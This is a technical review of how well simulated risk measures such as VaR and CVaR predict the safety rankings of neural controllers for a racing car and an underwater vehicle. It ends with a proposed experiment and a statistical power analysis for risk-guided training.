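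In this experiment, the choice of model affected the correlation about three times as much as the choice of risk measure. Moving from the nominal to the dropped-ray model raised the correlation by about 1 for both measures, whereas moving from VaR to CVaR raised it by about 0.3 on both models. The risk measure still affected which controller an engineer would pick. On the dropped-ray model, the lowest CVaR belonged to controller 6, which was the best on the learned model, and the lowest VaR belonged to controller 4, which came fourth of six. Cleaveland and colleagues found that controller 4 did well on the dropped-ray model at low β but fell behind as β rose, so its most extreme runs showed a risk that its VaR did not reflect. On the nominal model, controller 1 had the lowest risk by both measures.

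A gap in VaR between two models can change the ranking of the controllers only if its size varies from one controller to another. Between the nominal and learned models, the VaR rose by 10 cm for controller 6 and by 21 cm for controller 1, while the nominal VaRs were all within 5.4 cm of one another. The controllers therefore differed more in how well they handled bad sensor readings than in their VaR under the nominal model.

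### How realistic the lidar models were

Cleaveland and colleagues checked the lidar models by comparing the steering commands each controller gave on the models' output with those it gave on real lidar data. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become another. The commands range from about −15 to 15. For every controller, the learned model's results were much closer to the real-data results than the other two models' were, with distances of 0.9 to 2.4 compared with 2.0 to 7.9.

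The dropped-ray model was closer to the real data than the nominal model for three of the six controllers and farther for the other three, so greater average realism doesn't explain why it predicted the learned model's ranking. More likely, both models expose the same weakness in the controllers, a poor response to readings that are much too long. The comparison covers only about the first three seconds of each run, on the straight, so it doesn't show how realistic the models are at the corner, where a wrong steering command is more dangerous.

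None of the six controllers drove the real car in this study. The recorded scans came from earlier runs, and the "real" risks in the table come from a simulator with a learned sensor in one hallway. That sensor was imperfect even on the straight, where controller 5's commands on learned scans and on real scans had quite different distributions.

### Why the theorem could not predict the ranking

To measure Δ, Cleaveland and colleagues ran the dropped-ray and learned models 5,000 times from the same starting conditions. The largest difference between paired trajectories ranged from 2.57 to 2.93 m across controllers. The dropped-ray VaRs of the best and worst controllers are only 14 cm apart, so Δ would have to be 7 cm or less to guarantee that even these two keep their order. The measured values are about 40 times that limit. They may also underestimate the Δ required by the theorem, which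 must cover every possible pair of runs, not just the 5,000 sampled.

The upper bounds on risk are between 2.7 and 3.0 m. If the required clearance is 0.3 m, even a crash falls short by only 0.3 m, so these bounds are correct but useless. They are weak mainly because the theorem treats any difference in position as a possible loss of clearance. Two cars driving down the middle of a hallway, one 2 m behind the other, can be the same distance from the walls.

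A second theorem replaces Δ with the risk of the trajectory difference, which treats the difference as random instead of using its largest value. This reduced the VaR bounds to between 0.8 and 2.0 m, and the two controllers with the lowest bounds, 5 and 6, were also the safest on the learned model. But the calculation requires runs from the second system, and as Cleaveland and colleagues point out, an engineer could use those runs to estimate that system's risk directly.

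The second theorem also doesn't apply to VaR, although the paper uses it for VaR. The theorem assumes that the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks, which is true of CVaR but not of VaR. Suppose the nominal cost equals 1 in 8% of runs, the trajectory difference equals 1 in another 8%, and each is otherwise zero. Each has a VaR of zero at β = 0.9, but their sum equals 1 in 16% of runs and has a VaR of 1. Taking both VaRs at β = 0.95 would give a valid bound on the VaR of the sum at β = 0.9.

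### The underwater vehicle

The controllers' risk rankings were much more consistent between models in the second case study. Cleaveland and colleagues tested the four underwater controllers on both the partly linear training model and the detailed physics engine. Each controller is named after the safe range in its training reward. The risks, in metres at β = 0.9, come from 5,000 runs of the training model and 300 of the physics engine.

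| Controller | VaR, linearised | VaR, physics engine | CVaR, linearised | CVaR, physics engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10.12 | −7.94 | −7.03 | −4.37 |
| 15 | −1.89 | 5.08 | 2.31 | 13.12 |
| 30 | −8.29 | −6.03 | −5.27 | 8.78 |
| 50 | −10.07 | −8.40 | −7.37 | −5.49 |

The four controllers rank in the same order by CVaR on both systems. Their order by VaR differs only because controllers 10 and 50, whose linearised VaRs were just 5 cm apart, swap places. However, four controllers have a 1 in 24 probability of ranking in the same order by chance.

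The underwater controllers were also easier to rank than the six car controllers. They learned from different rewards, whereas the car controllers all learned from the same one, and one underwater controller was clearly worse than the rest. Their VaRs spanned 8.2 m in the linearised model and rose by 1.7 to 7.0 m in the physics engine, with the largest increase for the controller that already ranked last.

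The nominal risk can be misleading even when the ranking is perfect. Controller 30 had a CVaR of −5.27 m on the linearised model, well within the safe range, but +8.78 m in the physics engine. Its VaR there was still −6.03 m, so the problem appeared only in the tail average. The gap theorem would not have guaranteed the ranking here. To separate even the best and worst controllers, Δ would have to be at most about 4 m for VaR and 5 m for CVaR, but the measured Δ was between 20.5 and 41.3 m.

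Cleaveland and colleagues take the underwater result as evidence that lower risk in simulation goes with lower risk in the real world. They also say that the controller with the lowest nominal risk is likely to do best on the real system, and that their experiments confirm this. But they concede that the racing-car results show little correlation between the nominal model and the other two, which contradicts that claim. Neither case study measures risk on a physical vehicle, because the physics engine is itself a simulator.

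### Rankings on real robots

Comparisons with hardware have become more common since 2022, but most measure average performance. *Planner–Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (Saeed, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) tested three steering formulas with two route planners, both on a car of the same 1/10 scale and in a closely matched simulation. Each combination was run five times in each environment. Rank correlations between simulation and hardware were 0.77 to 0.94 for tracking accuracy and smoothness, but none of the controllers was a neural network.

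The averages transferred better than the spread. With one combination, the car's largest deviation from its planned path averaged 19 cm in simulation and varied by less than 1 mm between runs. On the real car it averaged 33 cm with a standard deviation of 17 cm, and reached 55 cm in one run. The simulator ranks the controllers fairly well, but its results vary so little that a risk measure has almost no tail to average. Saeed and colleagues also found that the choice of planner hardly affected the smoothness of the steering commands in simulation but affected it strongly on the car. The simulated car kept exactly to the commanded speed, while the real one exceeded it by an amount that depended on the planner.

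Earlier studies found worse agreement between simulation and reality. Saeed and colleagues cite work by Kong and co-workers on the F1TENTH car, in which the controllers' ranking in simulation did not hold on the real car. The simplest controller did best there, apparently because the more elaborate ones took too long to compute. They also cite Kadian and co-workers, who compared nine navigation models in a laboratory and in a scanned virtual copy of it. Success rates in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.18, and nine of the 36 pairs of models changed order. After Kadian and co-workers tuned the simulator's parameters, the correlation for the same models rose to 0.844.

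Most of the recent evidence comes from robot arms. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructs a robot's workspace as a simulation. On two tasks, three controllers ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real robot, although most simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the controller that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the two controllers' success rates were 40% and 35% on the real robot but 37.5% and 73.75% in simulation. Choosing between them by simulation would have lowered the real success rate by only five points. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) accounts for this with a score that weights each misranked pair by its real difference in performance.

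Learned world models, networks that predict the next camera image from the current one and the robot's action, can also replace a hand-built simulator. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.970 across eight controllers with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real-robot tests. The correlation improved as the number of trials increased. *AnyRank* (2026), using a different world model on 40 scenes, also found a high overall correlation with real results, but much of it came from one controller with unusual performance. The model gave no strong ranking of the others.

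These studies mostly count successes, and a simulator that predicts success may not predict safety. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on household tasks such as moving a filled container without spilling. In simulation, two controllers completed almost the same share of tasks, 32.0% and 31.8%, but their safety violation rates differed by six percentage points. Peng and colleagues also applied the same formal safety requirements to a physical arm. They report partial agreement with the simulation, which they consider a useful but imperfect guide to real safety problems.

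Violation rates are also hard to compare between a simulator and a real robot arm, because the arm can avoid violations by doing nothing. Peng and colleagues split the violation rate into the share of runs in which the robot touches a relevant object and the violation rate within those runs. If a controller touches the objects in 40% of simulated runs and violates a requirement in half of them, its overall rate is 20%. If it touches them in 80% of real runs and again violates a requirement in half of them, the rate is 40%. A racing car that always drives forward doesn't have this problem, so its violation rate might transfer better.

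Verification in simulation doesn't remove the need for a hardware test. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) ran controllers on real hardware only after they had passed verification in simulation. Even so, a standard reinforcement learning controller was severely unstable when it controlled a real cart-pole at 100 commands per second. Small networks trained directly with an evolution strategy transferred better. But in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) followed a similar sequence of training, statistical verification and deployment, and report that their controllers worked reliably on hardware, even under strong disturbances.

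### Learned models inside a verifier

The learned lidar model has a counterpart in proof-based verification, where a network that generates images replaces the camera. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) built such a network for a car that brakes for an obstacle. The network's inputs are the car's state and a few physical conditions such as lighting, so a verifier can check every image the network can produce under a stated range of conditions. A GAN's random inputs have no physical meaning, so a proof over a range of them doesn't correspond to any particular range of weather or light.

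With colour images, Akinwande and colleagues proved 4,677 of 10,000 small regions of starting states safe and found failures in 3,498. The other 1,825 were undecided, nearly all because the verifier had not yet reached them. The proofs apply to images generated by a network that replaces the camera, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects the two. They trained the network on frames from a driving simulator and measured its quality by how closely its images matched simulator frames it had not trained on. But a small error in the apparent distance to the obstacle can matter more than a large error in the sky. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) addresses this by also training its image model to make the controller act as it would on the original images. However, that model produces only one image per state,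 so it can't represent changes in lighting.

A small change in the sensor model can reverse a safety verdict. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) studied an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. They ran its perception network on simulated runway images and recorded the errors. They then assumed that every future error would stay within limits covering a chosen fraction of those recorded. They proved the controller safe from its starting state when the limits covered 99.68% of the recorded errors, but found it unsafe when they covered 99.7%, a difference of two images in 10,000.

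Lin and colleagues then used the stricter limits to choose a new controller. It has only two adjustable numbers, so they could compute the safety margin for many combinations, and they found some that stayed safe. This is a small example of using verification to guide design, and it worked because the error limits came from outside the nominal model. With perfect perception, the original controller would have passed, so they would have had no reason to change it.

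### What training should measure risk on

A controller's risk on the real system is its nominal risk plus its gap. Training on nominal risk reduces the first term without accounting for the second. For the six cars, the gap varied more between controllers than the nominal risk did, so reducing the nominal risk by a few centimetres could easily have made the real car less safe. Training on the dropped-ray model would probably have used the same computation better, even with a cruder risk measure.

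This comparison may still be too favourable to risk-guided training. The six controllers were trained on an ordinary reward, not the score used to rank them. Training that directly lowers the risk on a model can also exploit the model's flaws, so the correlation of 0.94 could be lower among controllers trained on the dropped-ray risk.

A designer who is unsure which perturbed model is right can mix several. Suppose half of the training runs use the nominal lidar and half use dropped rays, and the worst fifth of the dropped-ray runs all have a higher cost than any nominal run. The worst tenth of all runs then consists entirely of dropped-ray runs, so minimising its average cost is the same as minimising the CVaR of the dropped-ray model with a tail fraction of 0.2. CVaR thus automatically shifts training towards the harsher model. This is a problem if the harsher model is unrealistic. If one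 model drops all 21 rays, its runs will fill the tail, and the controller will train on situations where no steering command helps.

*SPiDR* (2025) shows that allowing for the gap during training can work. It adds a penalty to the safety cost, and was the only method tested that met the safety limit on a simulated racing car when the training simulator left out effects present in the test simulator. The penalty increased the training time for a controller that steers from images only from 30 minutes to 33. Researchers also used the method on a real four-legged robot.

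Another option is to reduce the gap itself. A controller that brings slightly different trajectories back together has a smaller Δ, so training could penalise the distance between paired runs on two models as well as the risk on each. Giving the controller less detailed inputs can also help. *SafeLoop* (2026) trains a module in simulation to decide when a robot arm should back up to an earlier safe position. The module receives four summary measures of risk instead of camera images. A separate network, adjusted with real images, computes these measures. Used unchanged on the real robot, the module reduced hazards by about 78% on average over three tasks, with 25 runs of each.

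## The experiment that would test the loop

The racing car that Cleaveland and colleagues used suits a test of their proposal because it has three lidar models and simulates quickly. The experiment below trains controllers by six procedures, each given the same number of simulated trajectories. It then measures each controller's risk on a lidar model not used in training.

The experiment would train controllers on the dropped-ray lidar and use the learned lidar only in the final test. The clean lidar would be a poor choice for training, because controllers' risks on it barely predicted their ranking on the learned lidar. If the loop failed after training on the clean lidar, nobody could tell whether the loop or the lidar model caused the failure.

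### Six ways to spend 50,000 trajectories

Each procedure gets 50,000 trajectories, the number Cleaveland and colleagues simulated to measure one controller on one lidar model. Trajectories used only to measure risk count toward this total, because otherwise the procedures that use a verifier would get extra data.

| Procedure | Use of the 50,000 trajectories |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | All go to training with the reward by Ivanov and colleagues |
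| Best of ten | Ten controllers get 4,500 ordinary training runs each and 500 runs to estimate CVaR; the engineer keeps the one with the lowest CVaR |
| Random replays | Ten rounds, each with 4,000 ordinary training runs, 500 runs to measure risk, and 500 training runs that replay 50 of the measured runs, picked at random |
| Risky replays | The same, except that the replays use the 50 measured runs with the highest cost |
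| Average robustness | All go to training, with the average robustness value added to the objective |
| CVaR | All go to training, with the CVaR of the cost added to the objective |

A replay starts the car from the same position with the same dropped rays and noise, but the current controller drives.

The last two procedures can share nearly all their code. Both add λ times the average of min(ρ, C) to the ordinary objective, where ρ is a run's robustness value and C is a cap. Without the cap, this is the average robustness. If C is the value that the worst tenth of runs fall below, raising this average lowers the CVaR, as in the return capping of Mead and colleagues. The gradient is a tenth of the CVaR's, which a larger λ can offset. All six procedures should use the same learning algorithm, such as PPO, so that the algorithm can't explain any difference between them.

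### What each comparison rules out

If controllers trained with risky replays turn out safer than those from ordinary training, repetition alone might explain it, whichever situations the car practised. Random replays have the same schedule and amount of repetition, so only a difference between the two replay procedures is evidence that choosing situations by risk helps.

The CVaR procedure has a similar problem. The ordinary reward has no term for distance to the wall, so any objective that includes the robustness value gives training new information. Corso and colleagues got their best result with a risk term at β = 0, where the term is an average. Comparing training on CVaR with training on average robustness would show whether concentrating on the tail improves the result.

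The researchers should also tune the crash penalty in ordinary training, since a larger penalty might produce the same caution. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that popular algorithms are sensitive to such settings. Tuning λ carefully but leaving the crash penalty alone would therefore favour the researchers' own method. They should try the same number of settings for every procedure, using only the training simulator, and then discard the controllers from these trials.

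### Why best of ten is the baseline to beat

Best of ten uses the same risk information as the loop, but only to choose among controllers that differ because training is random. The gain can be estimated from the six controllers from 2022, whose CVaRs on the learned lidar averaged 13.9 cm, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm. Picking the controller with the lowest CVaR on the dropped-ray model would have given a CVaR of 10.3 cm on the learned lidar, 3.6 cm better than average, without any retraining. If risks are normally distributed with this spread and the ranking transfers perfectly to the learned lidar, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 5.2 cm, better than the mean. But each of the ten gets less than a tenth of the training.

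Selecting among saved versions of one controller avoids much of this drawback. Corsi and colleagues trained a small robot to reach targets without a map. Late in training, it still succeeded at the task, but its safety score dropped because it had started to take shorter paths close to obstacles. An engineer could therefore train one controller for 45,000 runs, save it ten times along the way, and use 500 runs to measure each version. A small pilot study should test which form of selection is stronger, and the main experiment should use that one.

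The estimate used to select a controller can't also serve as its result. If ten controllers are equally risky and each estimate has a standard error of 1 cm, the selected one will look about 1.5 cm safer than it is. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found this kind of error in published comparisons on Atari games. An algorithm called CURL appeared to beat another called DER, but CURL's researchers had reported a maximum over several evaluations. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published result. The experiment here must therefore score the controller selected from each group of ten on the same fresh test as every other controller.

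### The final test

The researchers freeze every controller and simulate 5,000 fresh trajectories on the dropped-ray lidar and 5,000 on the learned lidar. The main result is each procedure's average CVaR at β = 0.9 on the learned lidar. Before training starts, they should write down this choice of main result, the number of training runs and the smallest difference that matters. Otherwise they could look at several tail fractions afterwards and report the one that favours the loop.

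They also compute a certified CVaR bound for each controller and report how many bounds are below zero. If the bounds for, say, 330 controllers must all hold at once, 5,000 runs are too few to certify even a controller that clears the wall by 10 cm more than required in its worst tenth of runs, but 10,000 are enough.

The experiment has to report task performance as well as risk. Corsi and colleagues found that their safety score was high at the start of training, when the robots stayed still or moved only a little. The racing car's network only steers, so it can't stop the car, but it could weave so much that the car doesn't reach the corner within the seven seconds of a run. A procedure should count as safer only if its cars get around the corner almost as often as those from ordinary training, for example within two percentage points.

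### How many trajectories per controller

To compare the failure rates p₁ and p₂ of two controllers at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each controller needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trajectories. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the power.

| Failure rates | Trajectories per controller |
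|---|---|
| 30% and 9% | 52 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | about 47,000 |

The 5,000 test runs are enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate. Most runs add little information because failures are rare. 4,700 runs would contain only about 47 failures at the 1% rate and 24 at the 0.5% rate.

### How many training runs

These figures are for two particular controllers, but the experiment compares procedures for producing controllers. Suppose two procedures are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of producing a controller that fails in 0.5% of runs and a 50% chance of producing one that fails in 1.5%. A researcher trains one controller with each procedure and tests both on 4,700 trajectories. Half the time, the two controllers have different failure rates, and the test almost always detects the difference. The researcher would therefore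 find a difference between equally good procedures about half the time, instead of the intended 5%.

The remedy is to repeat each whole procedure many times with different random seeds. For best of ten, one repeat means training all ten controllers again. If σ is the standard deviation of CVaR between repeats and d is the difference to detect, each procedure needs about 19·σ²/d² repeats. This gives 80% power in each of the two main comparisons, risky replays against best of ten and CVaR against best of ten. Each comparison is tested at the 2.5% level to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

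With σ = 3.4 cm, detecting a difference of 4 cm takes 14 repeats, 2 cm takes 55, and 1 cm takes 220. Extra test trajectories can't replace these repeats. If the costs in the tail have a standard deviation of 8 cm, the CVaR from 5,000 runs has a standard error of about 0.4 cm, which is small compared with 3.4 cm.

To detect a difference of 2 cm, six procedures with 55 repeats each would take 16.5 million training trajectories, about 18 times as many as Cleaveland and colleagues simulated for all their car controllers. The estimate of σ is rough because it comes from six controllers with two learning algorithms and two network sizes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.1 to 8.2 cm, so the number of repeats needed could be anywhere from 21 to about 320. A pilot study with about 20 repeats of ordinary training and best of ten would narrow this range.

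Such numbers are well above the three to ten training runs that Agarwal and colleagues report as usual in reinforcement learning. To see how much published scores depended on luck, they trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and drew smaller sets of runs from the results. They needed 50 to 100 runs to compare median scores reliably. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give guidelines for calculating the number of runs in advance, and warn that a test's real error rates can differ from the intended ones when the data violate its assumptions.

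Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a bootstrap confidence interval rather than only whether a difference is significant. A program draws 55 repeats of a procedure at random from the 55 available, allowing duplicates, and averages their CVaRs. It does this thousands of times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the averages. It has to draw whole repeats, because drawing single trajectories would ignore the differences between training runs.

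Agarwal and colleagues also prefer to summarize many runs with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters. This is less suitable for safety, because if a procedure produces a dangerous controller one time in five, the average would leave out those controllers. The ordinary mean is a better choice here, together with a plot of the share of controllers whose CVaR exceeds each level, which they also recommend.

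### A hardware test with few runs

Running each controller 5,000 times on a real car is not feasible. Recent work on robot arms offers two tests that let researchers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without the extra errors that come from repeatedly checking the data in an ordinary test.

STEP, which Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, counts successes and failures. The researchers set a maximum number of trials, and the method spreads the permitted 5% error evenly over them. It calculates in advance which pairs of success counts justify stopping after each trial. In one comparison on a real robot, separating success rates of 56% and 92% took 19 trials per controller with a maximum of 50 and 23 with a maximum of 500, so raising the maximum adds few trials. Small differences still take many trials to detect.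 A hundred trials per controller were not enough to separate 68% from 76%, and Snyder and colleagues estimate that about 500 would be necessary.

N-SCORE, a test from *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), compares two controllers using any score between 0 and 1. It starts with an evidence value X = 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies X by 1 + ξ·(new controller's score − old controller's score), where ξ is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier trials. If the new controller is no better on average, X has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so researchers can stop and declare the new controller better once it does. With ξ = 0.5 and a steady difference of 0.2, X grows by 10% per pair and passes 20 after 32 pairs.

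Graded scores can save many trials. On five real manipulation tasks with a planned total of 500 trials, N-SCORE needed 286 with partial credit, while STEP needed 376 with only success or failure recorded.

N-SCORE compares average scores, but researchers can choose a score that gives more weight to bad runs. For the car, the score could be its smallest distance from a wall during a run, divided by 0.4 m and capped at 1. If the required clearance is 0.3 m, comparing averages of this score is equivalent to comparing E[max(Z − α, 0)] from the CVaR formula, with α fixed at −0.1. The researchers would also need a tracking system, because Cleaveland and colleagues had no exact positions for the real car's runs.

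Both tests normally compare two finished controllers. To compare procedures instead, the researchers can train 55 controllers with each procedure and drive each controller once on the hardware. For a fixed number of runs, this gives the most precise average for each procedure, because every run samples a new training outcome. But 55 runs per procedure are only enough to detect large differences, such as failure rates of 30% and 9%.

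### Existing benchmarks that could host it

The F1/10 car is the most complete test system, with several lidar models and a physical version. The underwater vehicle would be a good second one. The simpler model that Cleaveland and colleagues trained on is available online, and the detailed physics engine could serve as the held-back simulator. Each run lasts three minutes, so if the engine runs in real time, 5,000 runs would take more than ten days per controller. Five runs from each of 55 controllers would take about 14 hours in total.

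Researchers could start with the MoGym toolbox and the simplified Racetrack task that Mazouni and colleagues describe. Racetrack is small enough to repeat the experiment hundreds of times, but researchers would have to add a robustness value and a second version of the track. The simulated racing car in *SPiDR* already comes with separate training and test simulators. The Robotarium, where Akella and colleagues searched for controllers, has both simulated and real robots.

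### Which results would count

The clearest success would be for either risky replays or the CVaR objective to achieve a CVaR on the learned lidar at least 2 cm lower than best of ten does, with equal task performance. The successful procedure should also beat its own control, which is random replays for risky replays and average robustness for the CVaR objective. If it beats best of ten but not its control, the control can replace it and takes less work. Ordinary training with a larger crash penalty would take even less work, if it did as well.

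If best of ten matches or beats both versions of the loop, engineers should simply train several controllers and select one. Showing a match requires a narrow interval, because too few repeats could also produce a non-significant difference. With 55 repeats and σ = 3.4 cm, a 95% interval extends about 1.3 cm on each side of the estimated difference. An interval from −1.0 to 1.6 cm would rule out a 2 cm advantage for either procedure, but one from −3 to 2.5 cm would not.

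The loop would fail if it lowered the risk on the dropped-ray lidar but not on the learned one. A controller can also improve in the verifier's scenarios and get worse in others. Suppose risky replays reduce crashes from 8% to 2% of runs when five rays are missing, but raise them from 1% to 3% when the lidar works normally. If the two conditions are equally common, the overall crash rate falls from 4.5% to 2.5%. If rays are missing in only a fifth of runs, it rises from 2.4% to 2.8%. The researchers should therefore report the crash rate for each condition separately and decide in advance how common each one is. They should also test conditions the verifier never used, such as a lidar whose rays drop out and come back during a run, as real ones do.
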